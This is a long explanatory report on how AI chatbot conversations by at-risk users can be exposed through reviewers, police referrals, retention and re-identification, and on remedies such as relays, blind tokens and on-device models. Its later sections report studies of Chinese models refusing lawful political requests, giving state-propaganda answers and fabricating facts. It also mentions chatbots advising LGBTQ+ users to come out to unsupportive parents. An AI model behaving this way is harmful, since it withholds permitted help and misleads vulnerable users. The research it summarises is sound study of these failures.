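Microsoft contractors who review the image editor in the company's Copilot assistant can see users' prompts, uploaded photos and the edited results, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. Some of their assignments contained sexual or potentially illegal images. Their job was to judge the accuracy of the edits, not to report anybody. Photographs are especially hard to anonymize. If a man asks for a picture of himself kissing his boyfriend in the style of an oil painting, the reviewer needs to see both faces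 to judge the result.

None of these reports describes a reviewer exposing a user to the authorities.

### A reviewer from the user's own community

A company that reviews chats in Luganda needs reviewers who can read the language, and most of these people live in Uganda or have family there. The smaller the language community, the more likely a reviewer is to know the person who wrote a chat.

Suppose a reviewer knows 600 people and reads 200 chats a day, 250 days a year, each from a different person. If the language has 5 million speakers and the chats come from them at random, about six of the 50,000 chats each year will be from someone the reviewer knows. With 1.5 billion speakers, the reviewer would see a chat from an acquaintance about once in 50 years. The reviewer wouldn't recognize every acquaintance from a chat without a name attached, but people tend to know others who live near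 them and use the same technology, which raises the number of chats from acquaintances.

In 2019 a contractor who reviewed Dutch-language voice assistant recordings for Google shared more than a thousand of them with the Flemish broadcaster VRT. Its reporters found some of the speakers from addresses and other details in the recordings. The reporters were investigating Google, but a reviewer who thinks homosexuality is a sin could use the same kinds of details to find gay users.

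The government can also pressure reviewers who live in the user's country, as it can any local staff. A contractor who rates random chats can't search for a particular person, so they would be less useful to the government than the Twitter engineer who allegedly looked up accounts for Saudi Arabia. A safety reviewer who can open a user's whole account would be much more useful than the contractor.

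Sending every chat to reviewers abroad is also risky, because they are more likely to mistake a local joke or proverb for a threat, which can lead to a call to the police.

### Reports to the police that nobody asked for

In August 2025, in the middle of a long post about mental health, OpenAI disclosed that it refers some conversations to the police on its own initiative. Many users were angry (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). US and Canadian law both allow companies to disclose data in an emergency but do not require them to, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). The company therefore has to decide when a conversation is alarming enough to report.

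Anthropic reported a 30-year-old Florida woman to the police in September 2026. On September 26 she allegedly wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and at about 1 a.m. the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages and its review team contacted the police, according to Asianet Newsable, which drew on the arrest report. Court records show a felony charge dated September 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. The woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary and reportedly denied any real intention to attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*.

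OpenAI made the opposite decision about an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its software flagged the account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed it and some wanted to call the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to the law firm Edelson's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later the user carried out a mass shooting that killed eight people.

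| | Florida | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the user wrote | A threat against a named target, then a mention of a new gun | Conversations about gun violence |
| Who found it | Software, then human reviewers | Software, then human reviewers |
| Decision | Report to the police | Ban without a report |
| What followed | Arrest and a felony charge | Eight deaths |

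OpenAI's policy chief, O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to the Canadian government that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI banned the shooter without making a report, but the ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for detecting banned users had missed.

Only one of the two outcomes is known, so the comparison makes a weaker case for reporting than it seems to. Nobody can say whether the woman in Florida would have hurt anyone. There is also no public count of the other users whose accounts OpenAI banned in 2025 for similar conversations and who never hurt anyone.

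The law behind the Florida charge covers written threats made "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", and Tom's Hardware suggests that a chat with Claude may qualify. If a court agrees, partly because reviewers can read chats, human review would have helped to make private writing a crime. A prosecutor in a hostile state could try the same argument against a user charged with promoting homosexuality or insulting religion. Her defense that she had told nobody would be weaker if the provider's terms let its staff read her chats.

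### How serious a threat has to be

OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation shows "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It used to look for evidence of planning, but O'Leary wrote that it can now notify them even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account.

Anthropic's consumer privacy policy in force from July 8, 2026 gives it more discretion. It can share data with the police or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes that include preventing "serious harm to any person or to property" and addressing "fraud or other illegal activity". The January 2026 policy already allowed disclosure to protect anyone's health and safety, so reporting the Florida threats didn't depend on the new wording. Anthropic's summary of the July changes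 mentions only "added clarity" about sharing data with third parties and doesn't mention the police. Tom's Hardware quotes the same clause on serious harm from a version that took effect on September 10.

Anthropic applies a narrower standard to emergency requests from police, which must involve danger of death or serious physical injury. US law may also prevent the company from using all of the broader clause. If the Stored Communications Act applies to chats, its emergency exception doesn't cover property damage. However, the Act wouldn't stop the company from giving a user's name to a foreign government.

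The clause on "other illegal activity" is the most worrying for at-risk users because it doesn't specify which country's law applies. Salma's question may concern something illegal where she lives. Nothing suggests that Anthropic would report her, and its staff would presumably find the idea absurd. Anthropic could rule this out by adding a few words, without giving anything up.

### Could a referral reach Salma?

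None of the publicly known referrals over suspected threats of violence is known to have exposed an at-risk user to a government that persecutes her. A referral could still do so without anyone at the company wishing her harm.

Suppose Salma writes that her brother has threatened to kill her over Nour, that she sleeps with a knife under her pillow, and that she'll use it if he comes into her room tonight. Software could easily flag this as a threat because it mentions a target, a weapon and a time. A careful reviewer would see that she is afraid and means to defend herself, but might also conclude, correctly, that somebody could die that night, and call for help. The police would then arrive knowing why her brother is angry, so the report would endanger her even though the reviewer had understood the conversation.

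Self-harm is less likely to lead to a police report at OpenAI. The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025) reports that the company didn't refer such cases to the police in 2025, to protect users' privacy. OpenAI's 2026 threshold still refers to harm to *others*. Anthropic's wording covers harm to "any person", which includes the user.

If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parent can't read the chats and gets only the information needed to keep the child safe. But even a limited alert could lead a parent to question the child or search the child's phone, as could an alert to an emergency contact under China's rules on AI companions. Adults would have more control under the "trusted contact" feature that OpenAI announced in April 2026, because they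 choose who receives the alert.

Somebody planning to escape can also look like a criminal. A woman might tell a chatbot that she has left Islam, has taken her father's bank card and will cross the border on Thursday with her 15-year-old sister. She is not planning violence, so she shouldn't meet OpenAI's threshold, but a reviewer applying Anthropic's clause could see theft and child abduction.

The user's safety then depends heavily on which police force receives the report. In the Brazilian and Strasbourg cases, the report went to the FBI, which told the local authorities. An American official therefore had a chance to ask what would happen to the user, although no published rule requires the FBI to do so. OpenAI has promised Canada direct points of contact so that OpenAI's reports arrive faster. That is sensible in Canada, but if other governments demand and get the same arrangement, reports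 would reach the user's own police before any official outside the country saw them.

OpenAI's human rights condition might not help either. Its policy on government requests applies that condition to legal orders, but the exception for emergencies requires only a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The policy doesn't cover reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

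### The case for reading and reporting

Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for reporting, because OpenAI had a warning that the police didn't have, and some of its employees recognized it. According to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that employees had raised alarms about how the company handled violent threats. In another Florida case, OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had written to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to charges including written threats to kill. Many American states require or allow therapists to warn a potential victim, and it is hard to explain why a company that reads a similar threat should stay silent.

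At-risk people also need companies to be able to report threats of violence to the police. A man who plans to attack a mosque or a gay bar may tell a chatbot first, and the people inside would want the company to report him. A privacy rule that forbade all referrals would protect him and put them at greater risk.

Human reviewers can also protect users from software's mistakes. A classifier can't reliably distinguish a novelist or a frightened woman from an attacker, so if nobody checked its flags, the company would have to ignore them all or act on many that were wrong. Similarly, the chatbots that advised LGBTQ+ users to come out to unsupportive parents are more likely to stop if a quality reviewer reads that advice and recognizes the danger.

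These arguments justify having people read some conversations and report some threats, but not to every police force, because the benefit depends on police who will protect people. If the police are likely to beat the user or hand her to her family, calling them may not save anyone.

Companies currently face more legal risk from reporting too few users to the police than too many. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for not warning the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and Florida's attorney general sued the company in June over a shooting at Florida State University. A woman in Uganda whom a company wrongly reported might be in prison, and would find it much harder to sue in California.

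### What the companies don't publish

Christakis writes in the second part of his study that the criteria, volumes and error rates of referrals are "almost entirely outside public view". OpenAI reported over 200 referrals for one quarter but gave no countries, reasons or error rate. It mentions "structured criteria" for assessing risk but does not publish them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts bans, appeals and reports of child abuse, but not reports to the police about violence.

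Christakis recommends that providers tell users, where feasible, when their conversations are escalated for review, or give them a log of who has had access. A company couldn't safely warn a would-be attacker straight away, but it could tell a user once it had dismissed a flag on her conversation. She would at least know that somebody had read it and could decide whether to keep using the service.

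Nobody outside the companies can measure how often reviewers are wrong about referrals, but Anthropic's bans give a rough idea of the possible range. In the first half of 2026, it reversed about 1 in 270 of all its bans and about 1 in 10 of those users appealed. If reviewers made mistakes at similar rates in referrals, between one and 21 of OpenAI's 200 referrals would have been wrong. A banned user can appeal and get her account back, but neither company has announced a way to appeal a referral, and the police would already have read the conversation by the time she could appeal.

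## Collecting and keeping less data

Court orders, recruited employees and safety reviewers can expose Salma's conversation only if the provider has a copy of it. Proton, a Swiss company, applies this principle to its VPN service by keeping no connection logs. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Proton VPN received 47 legally binding requests in the first half of 2026 to identify who had been connected to a certain server at a certain time. Proton denied them all because it didn't have the information.

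"Denied" is slightly misleading, because the requests had gone through the Swiss legal system and Proton would have had to comply if it had held the data. Some outside evidence suggests that Proton doesn't keep such data. The security firm Securitum inspected Proton's Swiss infrastructure for a week in May 2026 and confirmed that it followed the no-logs policy.

Proton's email service keeps more data and has to disclose more. It received over 9,000 legal requests in 2025 and complied with about 89 percent, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Proton Mail is not for anonymity*. Proton says in its *Transparency report* that it cannot decrypt the emails, but it has other data about its users. In one case it gave the Swiss authorities the payment details for an activist's account. They passed the details to the FBI under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which revealed that the account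 belonged to somebody in Atlanta. Both services belong to the same company and fall under the same country's laws, so their outcomes differ mainly because of what each service keeps.

Whether a company can keep no data also depends on the law. Proton VPN points out that Swiss law doesn't oblige it to save connection logs. Chinese law, by contrast, requires providers to keep network logs.

A chatbot provider can't fully copy Proton VPN. A VPN forwards encrypted data without needing to read it, but a language model has to process the words of a prompt and, for a follow-up question, the earlier messages too. An ordinary provider therefore has Salma's question in readable form for at least a few seconds, even if it stores nothing afterwards. (Special hardware can change this, as a later section explains.) Her question may also contain her friend's name, whereas a VPN's connection log would show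 only that she had been online.

### Keeping conversations for less time

The simplest measure is a shorter retention period. If Salma sends 20 messages a day, cutting retention from 30 days to one would reduce her messages on the server from about 600 to about 20, and a preservation request would cover only those 20. But a short retention period doesn't help if a court suspends deletion, as one did for most ChatGPT users in 2025.

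Christakis recommends that providers stop tying retention to other choices. One service he studied makes users give up their chat history if they don't want the company to reuse their chats more broadly. A user who wants to reread an answer next week should not have to let the company train on it.

Temporary chats stay out of the visible history, memory and training, but the provider keeps a copy linked to the account for up to 30 days. A temporary chat protects Salma from a brother who scrolls through her history, and from an investigator who arrives two months later, provided that OpenAI keeps its promise and none of its exceptions applies. It does not protect her from a court order that arrives within the 30 days. In Brave's podcast episode *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Erik Chi, who helped create the anonymous chatbot service OA Chat, overstates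 the problem when he calls such modes "completely a scam". His colleague Ken Liu describes them more mildly as an interface feature that users can't verify.

Under a zero-retention contract, the AI company doesn't keep prompts or replies, but it still keeps the customer's account and billing records. Salma can't buy such a contract herself, but an LGBTQ+ helpline could buy one and build a chatbot for its users. The helpline would need to be just as careful with its own logs, because a state that couldn't get the conversations from the AI company would try to get them from the helpline.

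It would be safer for AI systems to save nothing about a person to memory unless she asks. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive facts unasked, but it sometimes does. A model can leave out sensitive facts only if it recognizes them, and it may not recognize one in "User wants to spend more time with Nour". Turning memory off leaves the chats themselves in place, but it removes the short, searchable notes about the user.

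The default memory setting matters because few people change it. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students a simulated ChatGPT with a panel that drew attention to the memory switch, in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*. Only two turned memory off at any point. Most of the others said that memory saved them from repeating themselves or improved the answers. The simulation exaggerated the drawback of turning memory off, because doing so made the chatbot forget everything except the latest message. Providers also have a commercial reason to leave memory on. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the United States, and it uses past chats and memories to choose them if the user has memory enabled.

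Christakis proposes combining several of these measures in a "Sealed Mode" for topics such as health. It would have no training or ads, strict retention limits, separate personalization, as little human review as possible, and cryptographic protection. The mode would suit Salma well if it had a broad name and many users. If it were labeled "LGBTQ+ support", anyone who saw her usage records could guess what she was asking about.

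### Hiding who is asking

A provider can also let people ask questions without an account. It then has no email address, phone number or payment card details for them, but it still receives their IP address, a device identifier and the prompt.

A relay can hide the IP address. The relays that some resellers run can read every word, but Thomson and Wood (2024), in *Oblivious HTTP*, set out an internet standard for a relay that can't. It works like this:

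1. Salma's app encrypts her question with the public key of the provider's gateway, the server that will open it.
2. The app sends the encrypted question to a relay, which a different company runs. The relay sees her IP address but can't read the question.
3. The relay forwards the question to the gateway. The gateway can read it, but sees only the relay's IP address.
4. The encrypted answer returns through the relay, and her app decrypts it.

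This protection fails if one organization controls both the relay and the gateway, as http.dev's *Oblivious HTTP* warns. Separate companies could also collude, or a government could compel both. If both keep logs, an investigator can match a message that left the relay at 21:04:07 with a question that reached the gateway a moment later. If the relay keeps no logs, an investigator whose order arrives the following week will have nothing to match. It also helps if the relay and the provider are in different countries and neither has staff in Salma's country.

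A relay doesn't help much if Salma has to log in to use the chatbot. Unlinkable tokens let her show instead that she has paid, or passed some other check, without revealing who she is. They rely on blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a number that it can't see.

In a toy example of how this works, every result is the remainder after division by 33. The issuer keeps the exponent 7 secret and publishes the exponent 3, which anyone can use to check its signatures.

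1. Salma's app picks a random token number, 17, and a secret "blinding" number, 2. It multiplies 17 by 2³ to get 136, which leaves a remainder of 4, and sends the 4 to the issuer with her payment.
2. The issuer signs by raising 4 to the power of 7. The remainder is 16, which it sends back.
3. The app divides 16 by its blinding number and gets 8, a valid signature on 17.
4. Days later, the app presents 17 and 8 to the chatbot service. The service checks that 8³, or 512, leaves a remainder of 17, and marks the token as spent.

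The issuer has seen 4 and 16, and the service has seen 17 and 8. Even if they compare all their records, they can't tell from the numbers which buyer received which token, because for any purchase and any token, some blinding number would connect the two. Real tokens work the same way, but with numbers hundreds of digits long.

The Open Anonymity Project says that users of its *OA Chat* exchange a token for a short-lived access key, and that each session gets a new key so that the AI provider can't link sessions to each other.

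If Salma used both tokens and an oblivious relay, four companies would each know part of the story:

| Company | Does it know who she is? | Does it know what she asked? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile operator | Yes | No, only that she contacted the relay |
| Token issuer | Yes, if she paid with a card in her name | No |
| Relay | It knows her IP address, which the operator may be able to trace | No |
| AI provider | Not unless the question reveals it | Yes |

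Tokens don't prevent the relay and the provider from combining their logs to trace Salma's IP address. Timing can also weaken the anonymity that tokens provide. The issuer may see a buyer's IP address and the time of purchase. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2023), a draft standard for such tokens, counts both as part of the issuing record. If Salma bought a token at 9:00 and spent it at 9:01, and only three people had bought one that morning, an investigator would have three suspects. She would be safer if she bought tokens in advance from a service with many customers. A comment in the forum thread *ZK API Usage Credits* argues that the length and timing of answers could also link one user's anonymous requests, but it doesn't report a test on a chatbot.

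### What the words still reveal

In the Brave podcast, Liu distinguishes questions that are sensitive only because the provider knows who asked them from questions whose contents identify the person. Salma's original question is the first type, since thousands of people could have asked whether their feelings for a friend mean they are gay. But if she adds that she teaches chemistry at the only girls' school in her town, a relay and a token won't hide her.

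A prompt can be recognizable without a detail like that. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a provider could match anonymous prompts to users it already knew. They used about 172,500 conversations from 25,357 users in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and about 4,000 from 146 users or projects in SWE-Chat, a collection of developers' sessions with AI coding agents. They treated the newest quarter of the conversations as anonymous and the older ones as the history the provider held under each user's name. Software then searched that history for the conversations closest in meaning to each anonymous one.

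The researchers set the software so that it wrongly matched no more than 10 percent of users who had no history. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of the SWE-Chat users and up to 10 percent of the WildChat users. Random guessing did so for at most 5 percent and 1 percent, respectively. The SWE-Chat result comes from only about 30 developers, who may have been easier to match because they kept returning to the same projects. The WildChat result is probably the better guide for Salma.

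Suppose 10,000 people use an anonymous service, and 1,000 of them used to have ordinary accounts with the AI provider. At the WildChat rates, the provider would correctly identify up to 100 of the 1,000, but it could also attach a wrong name to up to 900 of the 9,000 who never had an account. Up to nine in ten of the names would then be wrong, though a security service might use the list anyway.

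The attack needs a history to match against, and a user who goes anonymous after two years of ordinary use has already given the provider plenty under her own name, unlike someone who has always been anonymous. Even without names, the software grouped anonymous conversations by author much better than chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. So if Salma gave her name in one chat, that could help somebody identify the others as hers.

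### Removing details before sending

Software on Salma's device can remove names and addresses before the provider receives them. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a tool that replaces such details with realistic substitutes. "Nour" might become "Leila", and a phone number would become a different number in the same format. The chatbot answers about Leila, and the tool changes the name back on Salma's device. It uses new substitutes in every session, so the provider can't use the name "Leila" to link two sessions.

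In tests with 11,322 labeled details, the tool detected 97.9 percent and protected 95.2 percent of those it detected. It therefore protected about 93 percent overall, so about 7 in every 100 details would still reach the provider. If a long conversation contained 20 details and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be roughly three in four.

The tool takes its substitute names from lists for 15 regional settings that use the Latin alphabet, so it isn't yet suited to somebody who writes in Arabic or Uyghur. It also doesn't try to stop inference from context, so Salma's job and the pharmacy across the road would remain in the text. Pham and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested a tool that replaced names with placeholders and removed quirks such as emoji and catchphrases. That tool had a negligible effect on how many users the software re-identified,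 probably because the subjects of the conversations stayed the same.

Another approach is to warn users and let them decide what to remove. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested a warning panel between March and June 2025. It appeared when a student tried to send a message containing details such as a name, address or date of birth, and let the student delete each detail, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake one.

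In the first session, without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. With the panel, three removed everything it flagged, five removed some of it and two removed none. The researchers deliberately left other sensitive details, such as health and financial information, unflagged. Five students noticed or suspected such details, but only one tried to remove them. Another student stopped using the panel after he opted out of training and turned memory off. Warning people about some sensitive details can therefore make them careless about others.

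The study was small and used fictional personal details. Everyone used the panel in the second session, so practice could explain some of the change. The study still gives a reason not to rely on names alone when designing a warning for at-risk users, since the panel would not have flagged the details that could incriminate Salma.

### What the chatbot shows, asks and writes

Neutral wording in notifications can protect users without any cryptography. A notification that reads "Your question about coming out" can out a user to a relative who sees their phone, while "You have a new reply" doesn't reveal the topic. The same applies to email subject lines and the titles that a chatbot gives to saved conversations. A provider could make neutral wording the default for everyone, so that using it wouldn't look suspicious.

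Deletion should also be quick. A single button could remove chats, uploaded files and memory entries together, so Salma wouldn't have to find three settings. But an officer who saw her press it might accuse her of destroying evidence. Automatic deletion every night would be safer, because the data would already be gone when he stopped her.

The model's own replies matter because they become part of the conversation log. A model could answer Salma by explaining how people tell friendship from attraction, without asking her to choose a label or beginning a sentence with "As a lesbian, you". It could explain how to make up for missed prayers without asking whether the user is Muslim. When useful advice depends on personal information, as it can with HIV, the model could describe what to do in several situations and let the user work out which one applies to her.

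Warnings are harder to get right. A person who is thinking about suicide might close the app if the reply opens with a paragraph about police and prison. It would be better to answer her first and then add a short, practical note, such as "This chat may stay on our servers for 30 days. You can leave out names and places." Christakis notes that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some people to censor themselves and others to reveal too much, so an accurate notice could help both groups. He also argues that warnings are not enough while the product keeps inviting people to confide in it.

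A warning that appears only when somebody mentions being gay or leaving a religion can create a new risk, because the provider's logs would then list the users who triggered it. The panel in the students' experiment avoided this by detecting sensitive details inside the user's browser. A provider could also show everyone the same notice. The students were completing assigned tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a frightened person would carry on after reading such a notice or give up on getting help.

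### What it costs to keep less

The strongest objection to keeping less data is that it also protects people who deserve to be caught. Proton didn't disclose what the 47 requests concerned, and some may have come from police investigating serious crimes. An AI provider that keeps nothing can still check a prompt when it arrives and compare an uploaded image with known abuse images. But it can't look back over several weeks to see whether somebody's interest in weapons is turning into a plan, or tell the police who that person is.

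Unlinkable tokens also make bans much less effective. If a fraudster misuses one session, the provider can cancel that session's key, but it doesn't know which other tokens belong to him. The issuer can limit how many tokens each customer buys, which slows him down but doesn't stop him. A provider could accept this risk for ordinary conversation, so that Salma can ask about her friend without an account, and require an account for tools that help people break into computer networks.

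Keeping less data also makes it harder to help someone over many conversations. A woman who has spent three months planning to leave a violent family would have to explain her situation again in every new chat. She would probably put the whole story into one long message, which could identify her more easily than the scattered remarks it replaced. Liu suggests keeping the personal history with a small model on the user's device, or in secure hardware, and sending a larger remote model only what it needs for each question.

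Finally, a user may need the record as evidence. If a chatbot told Salma to come out to her parents and they threw her out, she would have trouble proving what it had said once the provider had deleted the chat. She might also need the timestamps to show that police had planted a question on her phone. A provider could let users attach one conversation to a complaint and keep only that one, but the user would have to complain before the chat was deleted. Salma could save her own copy, but her brother or the police could then find it on her phone.

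## Running a model on the user's own device

Salma could avoid leaving a copy with any AI company by running the language model on her own phone. She would need an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and a phone powerful enough to run it. Engineers call this local inference, and it takes four steps:

1. **Download.** She installs an app that can run models and downloads a model file of a few gigabytes. Only this step needs the internet.
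2. **Load.** The app copies the model's parameters from storage into the phone's working memory (RAM).
3. **Read.** The app splits her question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the phone's processor runs them through the model.
4. **Write.** The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The app picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

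If the app still answers in airplane mode, the answer didn't come from a server. But the app could save the chat and upload it when the phone reconnects, so the user has to trust the app's developer.

Running a model on the user's own device removes two of the six points of exposure, the server and the reviewer. The AI company has no copy of her chat that a court could order it to preserve, or that a safety team could misread and report to the police. Her mobile operator can't guess the topic from the size and timing of encrypted answers, because no answers cross its network. She doesn't need an account with an AI company, though she may need one with an app store. Police can still search her phone, and a prosecutor can show a judge whatever they find.

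### How much memory a model needs

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by 8. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 16 GB of memory, more than most phones have. Developers therefore round the parameters to fewer bits, a step called quantization. At 4 bits, the same model needs 4 GB. Rounding to fewer bits shrinks the file further but makes the model less capable.

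The conversation needs memory too. For every token so far, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. Take a model with 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, and 2 bytes (16 bits) per number:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

A conversation of 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 English words, therefore adds 1 GiB. The total is about 5 GB, not counting the memory used by the phone's operating system and other apps. Many models use more tokens per word for less common languages than for English, so a conversation in Wolof may fill the same memory with fewer words.

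A phone with 8 GB of RAM would struggle with this, so developers make smaller models for phones. Google's Gemma 4 family has two. According to The Decoder, E2B takes up about 1.3 GB of memory and runs on phones with 6 GB, while E4B takes up about 2.5 GB and needs a phone with at least 8 GB. The downloads are larger, at 2.58 GB for E2B and 3.65 GB for E4B.

Speed depends on the phone. Google's *Gemma 4* reports tests of E2B on several devices. On the processor of a Samsung S26 Ultra, an expensive phone, E2B generated 47 tokens per second after a 1.8-second delay, so a 300-token answer would take about eight seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, it generated 8 tokens per second after a 7.8-second delay, so the same answer would take about 45 seconds. A cheap phone would probably be closer to the Raspberry Pi's speed, which is slow but usable.

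### Which phones people can buy

Most people in criminalizing states don't have a phone like the S26 Ultra. Phones under $100 made up 30 percent of shipments to Africa in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent of those to the Middle East, according to Le360's *Africa’s low-cost smartphone market comes under pressure as memory costs surge*, which uses data from the research firm Omdia. Tech-ish (2026) reports that phones under $200 made up 75 percent of African shipments in the first quarter. In Egypt, phones costing $100 to $199 made up 60 percent of shipments in late 2025, according to EMSNow's *Omdia*. In Southeast Asia, which includes Malaysia and Brunei, phones under $200 made up more than 60 percent of shipments, according to AseanTechSec's *Southeast Asia smartphone shipments fall 9% in 1Q26*.

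These shipment figures are broken down by price, not memory. Phones under $100 commonly have 2 to 4 GB of RAM and those between $100 and $200 have 4 to 8 GB, so the first group can't meet the requirement for E2B and only part of the second group can. Advertised RAM can also be misleading, because some manufacturers advertise 4 GB as 8 GB by counting storage that the phone can use as slow extra memory. The figures also cover only new phones, while many people use older or second-hand ones, which tend to have less memory.

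The AI boom is pricing some at-risk users out of the phones that could run a private model. Memory now accounts for over 64 percent of the component cost of a phone under $99, according to Le360, so the cheapest phones can't include extra RAM. Cyprus Mail's *Africa's smartphone market suffers first decline in three years* (2026) reports that shipments of phones under $100 to Africa fell by 34 percent in a year, partly because the AI industry has disrupted the supply of memory. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecasts that the average phone worldwide will cost 27.6 percent more this year.

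A laptop with 16 GB of RAM could run the 8-billion-parameter model comfortably. A teacher like Salma might own such a laptop, but she might share it with her brother.

### How good the answers are

In Google's own tests on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects including law and health, the smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, answered 60.0 percent of questions correctly. E4B answered 69.4 percent correctly, and the largest model, which has 31 billion parameters, 85.2 percent. Small models have improved quickly. E4B slightly outscored the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, which got 67.6 percent, although Google tested that model without step-by-step reasoning.

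They also say little about how well the models work in the languages that many at-risk users speak. Qualcomm's *Gemma-4-E4B-it* claims support for over 140 languages, but a model can support a language and still be bad at it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it evaluated did better in English than in African languages on average. Results were weakest in Wolof, the most widely spoken language in Senegal, and similarly low in Yoruba. Hausa, the main language of Kano, was in the middle. Translating from English or French into African languages was especially hard because the model has to write the language as well as understand it, as a chatbot does in every reply.

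The choice of model also affects how well it handles the user's language. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that trains small open models further on African languages, notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3 series has limited native support for those languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as predominantly English-focused. A Senegalese user who can write French might get better answers in French than in Wolof.

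A model's exam score is a poor guide to how safely it answers health, legal and asylum questions, where one wrong detail can cause serious harm. Someone who may have been exposed to HIV has to start preventive drugs within 72 hours of exposure, and an asylum seeker in the United States normally has to apply within a year of arriving. A model that gets either deadline wrong may do more harm than one that doesn't answer.

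A local model's knowledge also stops at the date of its training data. If Salma lived in Senegal and had downloaded a model before the country tightened its law, the model would describe the old penalties, probably with full confidence. Cloud chatbots have the same problem, but they can search the web. A local model can do so only if the app sends a query online, which brings back part of the risk she was trying to avoid.

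### Models that carry a state's censorship

Several of the best small open-weight models come from China, whose rules require AI providers to restrict content that threatens national unity. Running such a model locally keeps a user's chats away from the Chinese authorities, but the model's answers may still be censored.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition. They wrote each request in several versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China and 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy. Four American models refused 23 percent and zero percent, respectively. Two small open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, together refused 37 percent and 22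 percent.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the refusals came from the models' parameters or from filters on the companies' servers. The difference matters for local use because a downloaded model keeps whatever was trained into its parameters but not the server's filters. At least one Chinese model has censorship in its parameters. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 censored answers about China even when it ran locally, either by refusing or by giving a stock positive reply. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the same behavior passes to models distilled from R1, which are smaller models trained on its output.

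A refusal at least tells the user that something is missing. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked small open-weight models 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese and had another AI model rate the slant of each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure state propaganda). In Alibaba's Qwen family, refusals disappeared but the slant grew:

| Model | Released | Refused | Average slant of the answers |
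|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

With 16 questions, one answer changes the refusal rate by about six percentage points. The slant scores are also uncertain, since Frank found that AI judges detected political evasion two to three times as often as a human did. But human reviewers also classed 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers in Chinese as propaganda. They rated 88 percent of the answers from GLM-4-9B, another Chinese model, as accurate and none as propaganda, so a model's country of origin doesn't by itself show whether its answers will be propaganda.

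For a Uyghur user, this kind of slant affects the subjects he most needs help with. In an example from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), someone asks how policies in Xinjiang have reportedly affected Uyghur traditions, and the model replies that the Chinese government "has always been committed to protecting and promoting" them. A man whose relatives are in detention would recognize this as false, but his teenage son abroad might not.

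In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions, some of them about ethnic minorities, to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the models from China refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the questions, and the others refused at most 2.8 percent. Pan and Xu also found fabricated answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. They caution that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference between the models from China and the others.

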